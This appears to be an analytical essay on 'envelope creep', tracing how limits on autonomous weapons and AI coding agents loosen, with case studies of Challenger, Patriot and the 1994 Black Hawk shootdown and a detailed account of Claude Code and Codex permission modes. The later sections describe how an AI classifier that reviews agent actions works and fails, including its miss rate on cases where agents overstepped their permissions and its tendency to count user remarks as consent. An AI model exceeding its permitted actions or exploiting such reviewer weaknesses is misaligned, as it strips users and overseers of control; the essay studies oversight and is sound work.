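# Envelope creep: how limits on autonomous systems loosen under confidence, mission need and competition

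## What an operating envelope is and how it widens

An operating envelope is the set of limits within which an autonomous system may act without asking a person first. The limits cover which targets or files the system may act on, where, for how long, how many times and with what kinds of action. The term resembles aviation's "flight envelope", the range of speeds, heights and loads at which an aircraft can fly safely. Armed forces set operating envelopes for weapons, and software companies set them for AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks on a computer. These envelopes tend to grow, sometimes because people test a system and decide to trust it with more, and sometimes without a clear decision, so that a year later the system is doing things its operators would once have refused to let it do.

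People who write rules for autonomous weapons largely agree on which limits matter. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) wants a treaty that would limit the type of target, the duration, scale and geographic scope of operation, and the situations of use. The treaty would also require effective human supervision, with the power to step in and switch the weapon off. The main American rule, the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires a weapon to finish its attacks within a time and area that fit its commander's intentions, or else to break off or get more input from its operator.

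A loitering munition is a drone with a warhead that circles until it finds something to hit. Its crew might allow it to attack only air-defence radars, inside a box ten kilometres on a side, for thirty minutes, after which it must ditch. Nobody picks a particular radar at launch. The munition carries a "target profile", which the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) describes as a generalised pattern, such as the shape, speed or radar signature of a type of military vehicle. A sensor reading that fits the profile triggers the strike. Some loitering munitions already work this way, as do mines and the guns that warships use against incoming missiles.

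A coding agent, an AI program that writes and runs software on a developer's machine, can have a similar envelope. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has a setting called acceptEdits. Under this setting, the agent may create and edit files in its working folder, and run a short list of file commands there, such as those that make, move, copy or delete files, without a permission prompt, which is a request for the user to approve an action before the agent takes it. The prompt returns if the agent tries to use a path outside the folder or a link inside the folder that leads out of it. Anthropic also offers a stricter setting, dontAsk, under which the agent can use only the tools that the user has approved beforehand. The folder corresponds to the box on the map, and the list of commands corresponds to the target type.

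An operating envelope is what a system is permitted to do, which may be less than it is able to do. A munition that can fly eighty kilometres may be permitted to fly only ten. Claude Code's design separates permission from ability. Its permission modes determine whether the agent asks before acting, and its sandbox, a walled-off environment, limits what an action can reach once it runs. Some weapons have both an autonomous mode and a mode in which an operator must choose the target. Their envelope can widen without any new engineering if someone changes a setting, which only a rule prevents.

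### In, on and out of the loop

People usually describe the human part of an envelope in terms of a loop. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action. Human Rights Watch defined this category in 2012 as robots that can select targets and deliver force "only with a human command" (quoted in DiNapoli, 2026, *The End of the Loop*). With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, no person can intervene in time.

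Supervision works only if the person can intervene in time. Suppose a munition strikes four seconds after its software selects a target, but the supervisor needs ten seconds to study the picture and press abort. The manual would put that supervisor on the loop, but they could not stop the strike. Human Rights Watch and Harvard's International Human Rights Clinic (IHRC) recognized this problem early, and in 2013 they counted some weapons as "fully autonomous" because their human supervisors were on the loop only technically.

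The loop terms are not universally agreed legal classifications, according to Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?*, which also reports that states agreed in September 2026 on basic elements of a definition of lethal autonomous weapons. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, complains that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. People disagree partly because a system contains several loops. *Principles into Practice*, a text on the ethics of military AI, illustrates this with the AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile. The pilot identifies a hostile aircraft on radar and fires. The missile then flies to a set volume of space, switches on its own radar, finds the aircraft and steers into it. The pilot is in the loop for the launch but not for the guidance. For operating envelopes, the loop that matters is the one around the act that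 does the damage, such as the strike on a particular target or the command that deletes a file.

Dropping an approval step at that point widens the envelope even if the map and the target list stay the same. Let P be every action that the limits on target, area and time permit, and let A be the actions in P that need a person's approval. The envelope is P minus A. While the crew must approve every strike, A includes all the strikes in P, so the munition may search by itself but may not strike by itself. Removing the approval step adds every strike in P to the envelope, even though P stays the same.

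Approval has arguably moved earlier rather than vanished, because the person who drew the box and launched the munition approved everything inside it. ICRC itself holds that a human always makes the decision to launch. But approving a class of targets is different from approving one of them. According to ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems and international humanitarian law*, the user of such a weapon "does not choose, or even know" the specific target, or the precise time and place of the strike. The Department of Defense makes the same distinction. It counts a weapon as semi-autonomous if an operator has selected the individual target or a specific group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but a model of tank does not count as a specific group. Terminal guidance, the onboard software that steers a drone over the last stretch to a target a person has already chosen, therefore counts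 as semi-autonomous.

Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* takes the firmer position that human input in earlier phases cannot substitute for control during use. That seems right, at least where the box may contain something unexpected. If a civilian weather radar inside it emits a similar signal, the crew member at the approval step might notice. The box cannot replace that person's judgement, but keeping it small can support it. ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* gives letting a person exercise judgement over a specific attack as one purpose of limits on duration, area and scale.

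### Declared and practised envelopes

An autonomous system has a declared envelope, the limits written in a rule, doctrine, contract or product default, and a practised envelope, the limits its operators actually follow. The two seldom match, and either can be wider.

Armed forces have mostly used autonomous weapons within a narrower envelope than the declared one. The ICRC found that they generally use them only against military objects such as missiles, radars and warships, and mostly where no civilians are present. Many of the weapons do not move, and a human operator supervises almost all of them in real time. No general treaty on autonomous weapons requires these limits. The American directive does not forbid mobile weapons or longer target lists, but mostly requires senior officials to review them. Much of the restraint is therefore custom, and a force can loosen it without breaking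 any rule. Sari (2026) expects roughly that to happen as better sensors and machine learning make a wider set of targets practical in more environments. Armies used mines, which the ICRC counts as unsophisticated autonomous weapons, with far less restraint, and the harm to people eventually led states to write specific treaties.

The opposite gap, where practice is wider than the rule, is familiar from office life. A software team may require its developers to read each command before approving it. If they approve by reflex, the envelope in practice includes every command they no longer read. An auditor who looks only at the policy will miss this.

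### Four routes

The plainest way to widen an envelope is to change the rule, which at least leaves a dated, signed record. In June 2026 a US presidential memorandum ordered the secretary of defense to update the directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days and review it every year after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. That pace is new. The department first issued the directive in 2012 and, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, last updated it in January 2023. A yearly review could tighten the rule or loosen it, but the stated purpose, keeping up with what AI systems can do, suggests that loosening is more likely.

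Exceptions can also widen the envelope, but less visibly. Under the Department of Defense directive, senior officials may ask the deputy secretary to waive the review "in cases of urgent military need". One waiver is prudent, but a fifth for the same kind of weapon is closer to an unwritten new rule. Something similar could happen with a memo on counter-drone equipment that Secretary Pete Hegseth signed in September 2026. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that officials are to issue interim or time-limited approvals where testing points to low or manageable risk, and that commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of use. The memo covers all counter-drone equipment, autonomous or not, and does not change the rules on operational use. Its effect will depend on whether someone looks at the evidence again when an interim approval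 expires or simply renews it.

A software update can also allow a system to do more under an unchanged rule. The directive addresses this by requiring a new senior review of a modified weapon if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those that officials approved. Because the comparison is with the approved version, ten small updates ought to count as one large one. But somebody still has to add them up, and people can disagree about what "substantially" means.

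Commercial software has no such review. In older versions of Claude Code, sessions started in Manual mode, in which the agent stops and asks before most edits, commands and network connections. In newer versions, according to Anthropic's documentation, terminal sessions start in auto mode, in which a classifier (a second AI model) checks actions in the user's place. A company whose rule is "keep the default settings" has a much wider envelope after the update, even though its rule hasn't changed. Anthropic does show a notice the first time, and it doesn't override a different starting mode that a user has chosen.

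CSIS sees a larger version of the problem in weapons. Officials read the definition of an autonomous weapon as covering drones and munitions, but not the higher-level software that fuses sensor data, assigns targets and determines when to strike. That software can become more autonomous without coming under the rule. CSIS proposes defining it as a weapon too.

In the last route, the surroundings change while the rule and the software stay the same. A box that held only soldiers in March may hold returning farmers in May. A folder that held a practice project may now hold the passwords to a live customer database, and an agent with unrestricted access to the folder can reach them. The directive requires the armed services to monitor for changes in a weapon's environment that call for new tests. In Claude Code, the auto-mode classifier trusts the working folder and the remote code repositories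 linked to it when the session began, and treats any repository that someone adds or redirects later as untrusted. This catches a change made during the session, but not something put in the folder before it began.

### What counts as creep

Envelope creep is the gradual widening of the declared or practised envelope without either the evidence or the deliberate decision, or both, that the new risk requires. It occurs when a series of signed orders widens the envelope without tests, and also when a well-tested function gradually enters daily use without anyone in authority choosing it. Evidence-based widening follows a deliberate, authorised decision made after tests that cover the new conditions. Both processes can produce the same envelope, so an observer cannot tell from its size how it was widened.

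Mission creep differs from envelope creep in that the goal grows. A commander who sends drones to watch over a depot and later has them hunt smugglers has enlarged the mission, but the envelope is unchanged if a person still approves every action. Over-reliance on automation means that a person stops checking what the machine proposes. This often widens the practised envelope, as with the developers who approve by reflex. But envelope creep can also happen when people trust the machine very little. A crew may know that its targeting software makes mistakes and let it fire anyway because the alternative looks worse.

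Four questions separate creep from justified widening:

1. Who decided? There should be a person with the authority to do so, who knew that the envelope was growing. For the weapons that need senior review, the American directive names three officials who must approve before development and three before fielding.
2. On what evidence? Tests, error counts and incident reports qualify. The absence of complaints is weak evidence, since it may only mean that nobody was looking.
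3. Did the evidence cover the new conditions? Under the counter-drone memo, commanders who face the same threat can rely on test results that another service has already cleared. That saves time, but the same model of drone over a desert base and over a city airport makes for two rather different tests.
4. Can the step be undone? This means restoring the old limit, with the staff and habits it needs, as well as switching the machine off.

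Answering "no" to any of the first three questions suggests creep. The fourth question instead affects how much evidence is enough, since a step that people can quickly reverse may reasonably rest on less.

In an invented borderline case, an army guards an airfield with a gun that shoots down small drones, and the written rule requires an operator to approve every shot. Over six weeks the software proposes 410 shots. Operators approve 406 and refuse four, two at birds and two at the army's own drones. Then thirty enemy drones arrive in one night, the operators can't keep up, and several get through. The base commander then allows the gun to fire by itself at small drones within two kilometres from ten at night until four in the morning, while an operator watches and can stop it.

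The commander decided, which answers the first question if the army's rules give a base commander this power. Under the American directive, a supervised weapon that defends a staffed installation against a mass attack of this kind needs no senior review. The evidence is real but thin. Four of the 410 proposals were bad, or about one per cent. If such raids came every night, that rate would mean about nine wrong shots a month, roughly half of them at friendly drones, unless the watching operator caught them. The record also fits the new conditions poorly, because operators compiled it when single intruders came in by day and there was time to look. The first night still looks just about defensible, because the order lapses every morning and the army can ground its own drones during those six hours.

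A month later the raids have stopped, but the order still stands. The day shift has started leaving the gun in the same mode because it is less work, though nobody signed off on daytime use. Friendly drones fly by day, and nobody has tested the gun on its own with many of them in the air. This is envelope creep, even though the gun, the software and the two-kilometre circle have not changed since the first night.

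The people at the airfield had ordinary reasons for what they did. The software had a good record, and the airfield had to survive the night. If the enemy also had guns that already fired without waiting for a person, the case would include all three pressures that most often loosen limits: confidence, mission need and rivalry.

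## Confidence: why a good record loosens limits

The commander of the invented airfield let the gun fire by itself partly because operators had refused only four of its 410 proposals. Accident researchers were studying that kind of reasoning long before coding agents existed. Diane Vaughan, a sociologist, Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer, and Scott Snook, a US Army officer with a doctorate in organizational behaviour, each described a gradual loosening of limits that nobody quite chose. Their accounts are easy to confuse, but they identify different causes, so an auditor who relied on the wrong one would examine the wrong records.

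### Challenger, flight by flight

The space shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters were built from steel segments. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint, the secondary ring serving as backup for the primary. Neither NASA nor the contractor, Morton Thiokol, expected hot gas to damage the rings, so the limit on damage was in effect zero. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced how that limit changed.

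In 1977, before the shuttle's first flight, Thiokol filled a booster case with pressurized water and found that the joint opened, although its engineers had calculated that it would close. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". He drafted two more memos, in 1978 and 1979, and the commission found no reply to either.

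On the space shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, hot gas eroded a primary O-ring in a booster joint by 0.053 inches. The shuttle returned safely, and nobody raised the damage at the readiness review for the next flight. A year later NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center accepted that the backup ring might fail to seal once the joint had opened, and reclassified the joint as one whose failure could destroy the vehicle. The joint no longer met a programme rule requiring redundancy, so officials signed a waiver in March 1983, less than a week before a launch. Many managers still assumed that the backup would work in all but the worst cases.

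In February 1984 a single flight damaged two primary rings. Thiokol calculated that gas could erode a ring by 0.090 inches at most, and in a laboratory test a ring with 0.095 inches missing had still held pressure. NASA accepted possible erosion on the next flight because of that margin of about five per cent. Meanwhile engineers had raised the pressure used to test the seals. The higher pressure blew holes in the protective putty that let gas reach the rings. As test pressure increased in the booster's nozzle joint, the share of flights with ring trouble there rose from 12 per cent to 56 and then to 88.

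The January 1985 flight had the coldest joints so far, at 53°F. Gas got past primary rings, and heat reached a secondary ring for the first time. Thiokol named cold as a factor and judged the condition undesirable but acceptable. Its briefing was 18 pages long, but the version that reached the top-level review was one page and did not mention temperature.

Then, in April 1985, a primary ring in a nozzle joint never sealed and eroded by 0.171 inches, nearly twice the supposed maximum. The backup ring held, though the gas eroded it too. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, imposed a launch constraint, a formal hold that he had the authority to waive, and he waived it six times in a row. Thiokol's bench tests that year had found that a squeezed ring stayed in contact with the metal at 100°F, but at 50°F it lost contact and had not regained it after ten minutes.

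Challenger flew on 28 January 1986 with its joints at 31°F, 22 degrees colder than on any earlier flight, and broke up after 73 seconds, killing the crew of seven. Thiokol's engineers had objected the night before. The commission found that the people who made the final decision did not know about Thiokol's first written advice against launching below 53°F.

### Mistake or misconduct

The commission concluded that NASA and Thiokol had accepted rising risk because they "got away with it last time". The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, compared this to Russian roulette. His *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* especially criticizes the claim that the rings had a "safety factor of three", which was based on the fact that erosion had gone only a third as deep as a ring could stand. He wrote that if a new bridge cracks a third of the way through a beam under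 its normal load, there is no safety factor, because the design has failed.

Feynman found the same loosening in the limits for the shuttle's main engines. NASA began with a rule that a part could fly for half the time that two test samples had survived. When blades in a fuel pump began to crack, the earliest after 1,375 seconds of running (adjusted for power), the limit became 1,375 seconds instead of half that. Finally officials no longer counted cracks as failures, only blades that had broken through, and by that definition no engine had failed.

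In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) described looking for organisational misconduct in the Challenger case, with more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents to work from, and finding none. She closely examined three supposed rule violations, including two from 1985, and found that all three complied with NASA's rules. Engineers inspected and analysed the damage, filed the papers and got the signatures. But each review measured the latest damage against what earlier reviews had accepted, so the standard kept moving even though the procedure stayed the same. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* defines her term for this, normalization of deviance, as departures from norms becoming ingrained through production pressure, poor communication and workplace culture. In a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, she rejected Feynman's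 comparison outright, because the analysis and the later successful flights had convinced people that flying was safe.

Feynman's and Vaughan's accounts are more compatible than they appear. Feynman criticized the inference that past successful flights showed the shuttle was safe, and Vaughan described how honest people came to believe it. Her finding is harder to act on for anyone who has to enforce an operating envelope, because a search for broken rules at NASA would have found very little. A named official made each decision on the record, but the evidence behind those decisions was inadequate.

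Vaughan's method has a weakness, because she studied an organisation that was chosen for having had a disaster, and plenty of others presumably accept small anomalies for decades without one. The loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003 adds a little evidence. Foam had been breaking off the fuel tank for years, perhaps on every flight, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *History As Cause* (2003) applied Vaughan's term to it. Vaughan noted that, days after the accident, the programme manager held up a piece of foam and said NASA had been comfortable with it. Columbia is good evidence that the process happens and can kill, but as a second disaster at the same agency it does little to show how often it does.

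### Cost, effort and distance from the rule book

*Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) explains drift without assuming that anyone holds a mistaken belief. It describes work as movement within a space that has three boundaries. Beyond the first the firm goes bankrupt, beyond the second the workload becomes unbearable, and beyond the third, the boundary of acceptable performance, control is lost and accidents happen. People vary how they do a job from day to day. Management pushes them away from bankruptcy, and they look for easier ways to work, which moves them away from the workload boundary. Both pressures push towards the accident boundary, so the otherwise random variation drifts in that direction.

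The record matters in this model because well-designed systems have several layers of protection. If someone skips one layer, the others hold and nothing visible happens. The next person sees a clean record and skips another. Rasmussen's example was the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. People in vessel design, harbour design, cargo, passenger management and scheduling had each saved time or money in ways that made sense from their position, but none of them could see the whole system. He thought that if one "root cause" had been removed, another would have set off the accident.

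On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15s shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard, according to *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review by GAO, Congress's audit office. The weather was clear, and a radar aircraft was overseeing the zone. In his book *Friendly Fire*, Snook attributes the shootdown to practical drift, which his publisher, Princeton University Press, describes as the "slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure".

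Under the written plan, fighters would sweep the zone before anyone else entered, and everyone inside would use the same radio frequency and identification code. Over nearly three years, the army's helicopter crews had come to fly in ahead of the fighters, stay on another frequency and keep using the code meant for outside the zone. This worked day to day because helicopters and fighters seldom met. The day's tasking order carried no details of the helicopter flight, according to The National Interest's *Tragedy*, and the radar controller did not tell the F-15 pilots about it. The pilots believed there were no friendly aircraft in the zone, as the rules required, and mistook the Black Hawks for Iraqi helicopters.

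In Snook's account, people died because each unit had drifted from the original plan while assuming that the others had not. The army's shortcut was harmless until two units depended on each other to follow that plan.

NASA's declared operating envelope widened through successive approvals. In Snook's case, the declared envelope stayed the same while practice moved away from it. Rasmussen's pressures can change either the declared envelope or practice. Vaughan's process can be traced by putting the approvals in date order and comparing the newest with the oldest. Finding Snook's requires watching what crews do and asking each unit what it thinks its neighbours are doing. Evidence of Rasmussen's pressures is more likely to be in budgets and staffing tables. Confidence matters most in Vaughan's account. In the other two, it mainly makes people less likely to stop taking a shortcut, because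 the shortcut has never hurt anyone.

### How much a clean record can prove

If a system has the same chance *p* of failing at every use, independently of other uses, the chance of *n* uses without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. A record that clean would turn up only one time in twenty when (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). This is a 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate. For large *n* it is very nearly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and statisticians call this approximation the rule of three.

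After 1,000 runs without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/1,000, or 0.3 per cent. If an operator then removes the system's limits for 20,000 further runs, the record is compatible with up to about 60 failures.

Sixty failures is an upper bound, and the true rate could be a tenth as high, or zero. A thousand clean runs can't separate these cases very well, because a system that fails on average once in a thousand uses would still complete a thousand without failure more than a third of the time. Someone who began by treating every failure rate as equally likely would, after those 1,000 clean runs, expect about 20 failures in the next 20,000 and put the chance of having none at about 5 per cent.

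The shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew before Challenger. That record puts a 95 per cent upper bound of about one in eight on the chance of losing a crew on any flight. NASA's management claimed the chance was one in 100,000. Supporting that from the record alone would take about 300,000 flights without a loss. Feynman made a rougher version of this point, that n flights without a failure show only that the failure rate is probably below 1/n.

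The calculation also depends on what counts as a failure. No shuttle had been lost in 24 flights, a reassuring record, but the commission counted seven flights on which heat had damaged O-rings. That rate of damage is a reason to stop. Redefining a cracked blade as a maintenance matter also lowers the failure count, as does leaving near misses out of the log.

Damage was also more common on colder flights. It occurred on three of the 20 flights with joints at 66°F or warmer, and on all four flights at 63°F or colder. The managers who met the night before the launch had compared only the damaged flights, which on their own show no pattern with temperature. No flight had taken place near 31°F.

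The more serious limit on the rule of three is that its bound holds only if the next uses resemble the past ones in task and surroundings. Suppose that, after widening, a share *w* of the tasks are of a new kind with an unknown failure rate *q*. The overall failure rate is then (1 − *w*)*p* + *wq*. The thousand clean runs cap *p* at 0.3 per cent, but none of them tested the new kind of task, so *q* could be as high as 100 per cent. If one task in ten is new, the cap on the overall rate rises from 0.3 to 10.3 per cent, almost entirely because of the untested tasks.

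Everyone expects the failure rate on new tasks to be below 100 percent. That estimate has to come from something other than the thousand runs, such as tests, an understanding of the mechanism, or a judgement that the new tasks are like the old ones. That judgement may be quite sound.

Removing a human approval step also changes a system's surroundings, though this is easy to miss. The gun and its operators together achieved the airfield's six weeks without a wrong shot, so that record doesn't show how the gun would perform alone. The problem is harder with coding agents whose users approve nearly everything, because an approval is evidence of the agent's reliability only if somebody read the request.

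### Patriot, 1991 to 2003

Patriot is an American ground-based air-defence missile system. Its software sorts radar tracks by features such as speed and flight path into classes, including aircraft, ballistic missiles and anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. In semi-automatic mode an operator must order each shot, while in automatic mode the system fires at tracks that meet its criteria unless an operator stops it. Automatic mode is useful because an incoming ballistic missile may leave the crew only seconds to respond.

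Patriot became famous in the 1991 Gulf War, when it defended cities and bases in Saudi Arabia and Israel against Iraqi Scud missiles. But Congress's auditors reported in 1992 that strong evidence of a destroyed warhead existed for only about nine per cent of the engagements. They had also investigated a failure outside the system's design conditions, at Dhahran, where a Scud killed 28 American soldiers. The battery there had been running continuously for over 100 hours, far longer than its designers had expected, and a small rounding error in its clock had grown to about a third of a second, enough to make the radar look in the wrong place.

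On 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile coming at the battery, and a person ordered the shot. The British inquiry found that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, that the Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed, and that Patriot crews were trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

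Ten days later a battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, this time after the software had reported a ballistic missile. Headquarters ordered the launchers from standby to ready, apparently meaning only to prepare, but the system was in automatic mode and fired once they were ready. The people who were supposed to be on the loop seem not to have realised that the order would let the system fire. In the earlier shootdown over Kuwait, the human in the loop had a minute to decide and agreed with the system.

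In a 2005 report, the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot a substantial success against ballistic missiles, engaging nine. It also criticised the identification equipment, the poor links between batteries and other forces, and a largely automatic operating style in which operators were trained to trust the software. That style suited a heavy missile attack, but the batteries faced about 41,000 friendly sorties and nine enemy missiles.

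The rate of two shootdowns in 41,000 sorties, or about one in 20,000, is misleading. The system's eleven targets were nine missiles and two friendly aircraft, so 18 per cent of them were friendly. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles, the same two mistakes would have been about 0.2 per cent of the shots. Automatic mode can therefore become a bad choice when a war full of missiles is followed by one full of friendly aircraft, even if the software gets no worse.

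John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot for decades, put more of the blame on people's attitude to the machine. In *Patriot Wars* (2017) he argued that the Army trusted the automation too much after the 1991 Gulf War, and that training focused on routine drills instead of the expertise operators needed to question a classification. He also doubted that people are good at watching a mostly reliable system for hours and stepping in at the right second. If he is right, a better warning light would not have prevented the Tornado shootdown.

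Confidence explains part of this case. Patriot already had an automatic mode, and trust from one war discouraged people from restricting it for another. Nobody widened its envelope step by step, as NASA did with the O-rings. Failed identification equipment and missing radio links might have caused the Tornado's loss even with a sceptical crew. The Army afterwards restricted automatic engagement and returned more of the decision to operators, in line with the board's advice. It kept the mode because ballistic missiles were still a threat.

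### When trust is the right response

It is reasonable for a good record to affect trust. In *Trust in Automation* (2004), a standard review of the research, John Lee and Katrina See describe the goal as trust that matches a system's real capability, and they call this match calibration. People who trust automation too much rely on it where it fails, and people who trust it too little ignore it when it would have done better than they do. A pilot who switches off a reliable warning because of one false alarm has made a calibration error, as the Patriot crew did.

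Lee and See also asked how specific trust is, meaning whether people trust a particular function at a particular time or the machine as a whole. This seems to me the most useful idea for envelopes, because the Patriot crews' trust might have been well calibrated for ballistic missiles, but it spread to a different function of the same software.

Limits that leave capability unused can also waste time and money. A human check is worth making only if *p* × *d* × *C* is greater than *c*, where *p* is the chance of failure, *d* is the share of failures the checker would catch, *C* is the cost of a failure and *c* is the cost of the check. A check that takes 15 seconds of a developer's time, at 60 dollars an hour, costs 25 cents. If *p* is 0.3 per cent, the pessimistic figure, and the checker catches half the failures, the check is worth making only if a failure costs more than about 167 dollars.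 That makes it well worth checking an action that could delete a customer database, but not one that could only misname a file, where 20,000 checks would take 83 hours.

Rasmussen gives another reason not to keep every limit where it started. He observed that workers practically never follow written rules to the letter, and that departing from them is often rational given the time and workload. This is why civil servants can strike by obeying the rules exactly. He expected a very wide safety margin to erode unpredictably under pressure, so working close to a boundary that everyone can see may be safer.

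A good record justifies loosening a limit only if people know where the boundary of safe operation is, and at NASA they did not. The record should be long enough for the stakes, the new uses should resemble the old ones, and someone should have been counting near misses as well as disasters. A shorter record can be enough if people understand the mechanism or if failures are easy to repair. Aviation regulators did something like this when they extended, in stages, how far twin-engined airliners could fly from the nearest airport. In 2003, Patriot met most of these conditions for shooting at ballistic missiles, but it had no comparable record of telling friendly jets from missiles in a crowded sky.

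## AI coding agents: from approving each action to automatic approval

A developer using a coding agent may answer dozens or even hundreds of permission prompts a day, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), whereas a Patriot crew decides on a handful of shots in a war. In August 2026 Anthropic handed most of those decisions to a second AI model, unless the user chose otherwise. By then, developers had been loosening the checks themselves for months. Anthropic published figures on how they did it, so outsiders can compare Claude Code's declared envelope with its practised one, which they can rarely do for weapons.

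### Five ways to check an agent

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a failing test. The agent has to read some files, edit two of them, run the tests, download a software package and upload the result to the team's shared repository.

In Claude Code's Manual mode, the developer gets a prompt before most of these steps, and it matters how much one yes covers. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, a user who approved the first command in a sequence used to approve the rest of the sequence as well. OpenAI gave each command its own approval in version 0.104.0, according to Daniel Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Approval Framework*. (He runs a website about Codex and is not the Vaughan who studied Challenger.)

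A developer who has approved the same test command thirty times can write an allow-rule, which lets matching commands run without a prompt. A rule for that one command has little effect on oversight, but allowing any Python program removes nearly all of it, because such a program can delete files or use the network. Allow-rules shrink A, the set of actions that need a person's approval, without changing P, the set of permitted actions.

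A sandbox reduces P. By default, Codex can write only to its workspace and has no network access, and within those limits it edits files and runs commands without asking (OpenAI, *Agent approvals & security*). In the example, the edits and tests would run without a prompt, and the agent would stop at the download. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, of which 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and the other 720 would have interrupted someone.

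A classifier answers the requests that would have gone to the person. In Claude Code's auto mode, the user's own rules generally apply first, then file reads and edits inside the working folder mostly go ahead, and the classifier checks the rest. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026), the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic strips out the agent's own explanations, so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve an action, and the contents of files and web pages, where an attacker may have planted instructions. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and looks for another way. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. In the example, the classifier would normally let the agent install a package that the project already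 lists and upload the fix to the team's repository, but it would block an attempt to post private code on a public site.

The classifier works in two passes. The first is quick, answers only "block" or "allow", and leans towards blocking. The second is slower and re-examines whatever the first flagged. On 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's own staff, the first pass alone would have blocked 8.5 per cent of the harmless ones, and the full system blocked 0.4 per cent. But on 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped, the second pass raised the share that got through from 6.6 to 17 per cent, which Anthropic accepted in exchange for fewer false alarms. With only 52 cases, the full system's true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly counted something the user said as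 consent.

The last option is to skip permission checks. Claude Code has a mode that does this, though it still stops for a few actions, such as deleting critical folders. Codex has an equivalent called Full Access.

OpenAI's documentation describes Codex's classifier, Auto-review, as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox keeps the same borders. P therefore stays the same, but A shrinks, so the envelope grows. Auto-review approved 713 of the 720 actions that reached the border in OpenAI's snapshot, which expanded the envelope from 9,280 actions to 9,993.

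### How the defaults moved

Until 2026, Claude Code prompted new users to approve every file write and shell command (an instruction typed to the operating system). Anthropic introduced auto mode as an option on 24 March 2026. In the announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), it called the existing default "purposefully conservative" and complained that users couldn't start a large task and walk away. Auto mode became a default less than five months later.

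| Date in 2026 | Product | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 24 March | Claude Code | Auto mode appears as a research preview on the Team plan |
| 23 April | Codex | Auto-review appears as an option |
| 10 July | Claude Code | Auto mode becomes available to all users, still as an option |
| 7 August | Codex | A new command-line option hands approvals to Auto-review; the old "full auto" option goes |
| 14 August | Claude Code | Auto mode becomes the default on the Pro, Max and Team plans |
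| 22 October | Most Claude apps | Anthropic announces auto mode as the default from the following week on the same three plans |
| By late November | Claude Code | Auto mode is the default on every plan and cloud provider, in the terminal and the VS Code editor |

In August Anthropic kept the old default for business customers on its Enterprise plan and those who reach Claude through a cloud provider, to give their administrators time to review the change. It planned to move them within a month. According to the current version of Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, exceptions to the new default include organisations that have applied the company's settings for American health-privacy law and runs that a script launches with nobody watching. Both still start in Manual mode. In a scripted run, the agent can't take an action that needs approval unless somebody has arranged for it beforehand.

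The early default in OpenAI's Codex, "Suggest", asked before every file write and every command, according to FreeAcademy's *Approval Modes*. OpenAI later let the agent edit files and run routine commands inside the workspace by default. This loosened the approval rule, while the sandbox limited the damage the agent could do. Some users disliked the change. In *How to get Codex to ask for approval before making any changes*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one person wanted the prompts before edits back and wondered whether OpenAI had removed them.

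OpenAI hasn't followed Anthropic in making its classifier the default. OpenAI's guide to permissions still recommends "Ask for approval" for most tasks, and desktop app users have to turn on Auto-review or Full Access in the settings before either appears in the menu. Codex's release notes from 29 October to 18 November, collected in Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026), list no change to this default. The end of "full auto" in August restricted Codex less than the name suggests, because that mode had always run inside a sandbox, as PromptLayer's *Codex approval mode* explains, and unrestricted access remains available. OpenAI did tighten the sandbox that month. From version 0.150.0, the sandbox blocks a request when it can't determine whether the policy allows it, according to Daniel Vaughan's *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (2026).

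Other coding agents have much the same modes. Snowflake, a data company, offers an auto mode with a classifier in its coding agent, but warns in its documentation that the mode "isn't a security boundary". If the classifier fails, the user gets the ordinary prompt. OpenClaw, another agent, has ask, auto and full modes. In auto mode, an automatic reviewer handles any command that isn't on the user's list before turning to a person.

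### What users had already loosened

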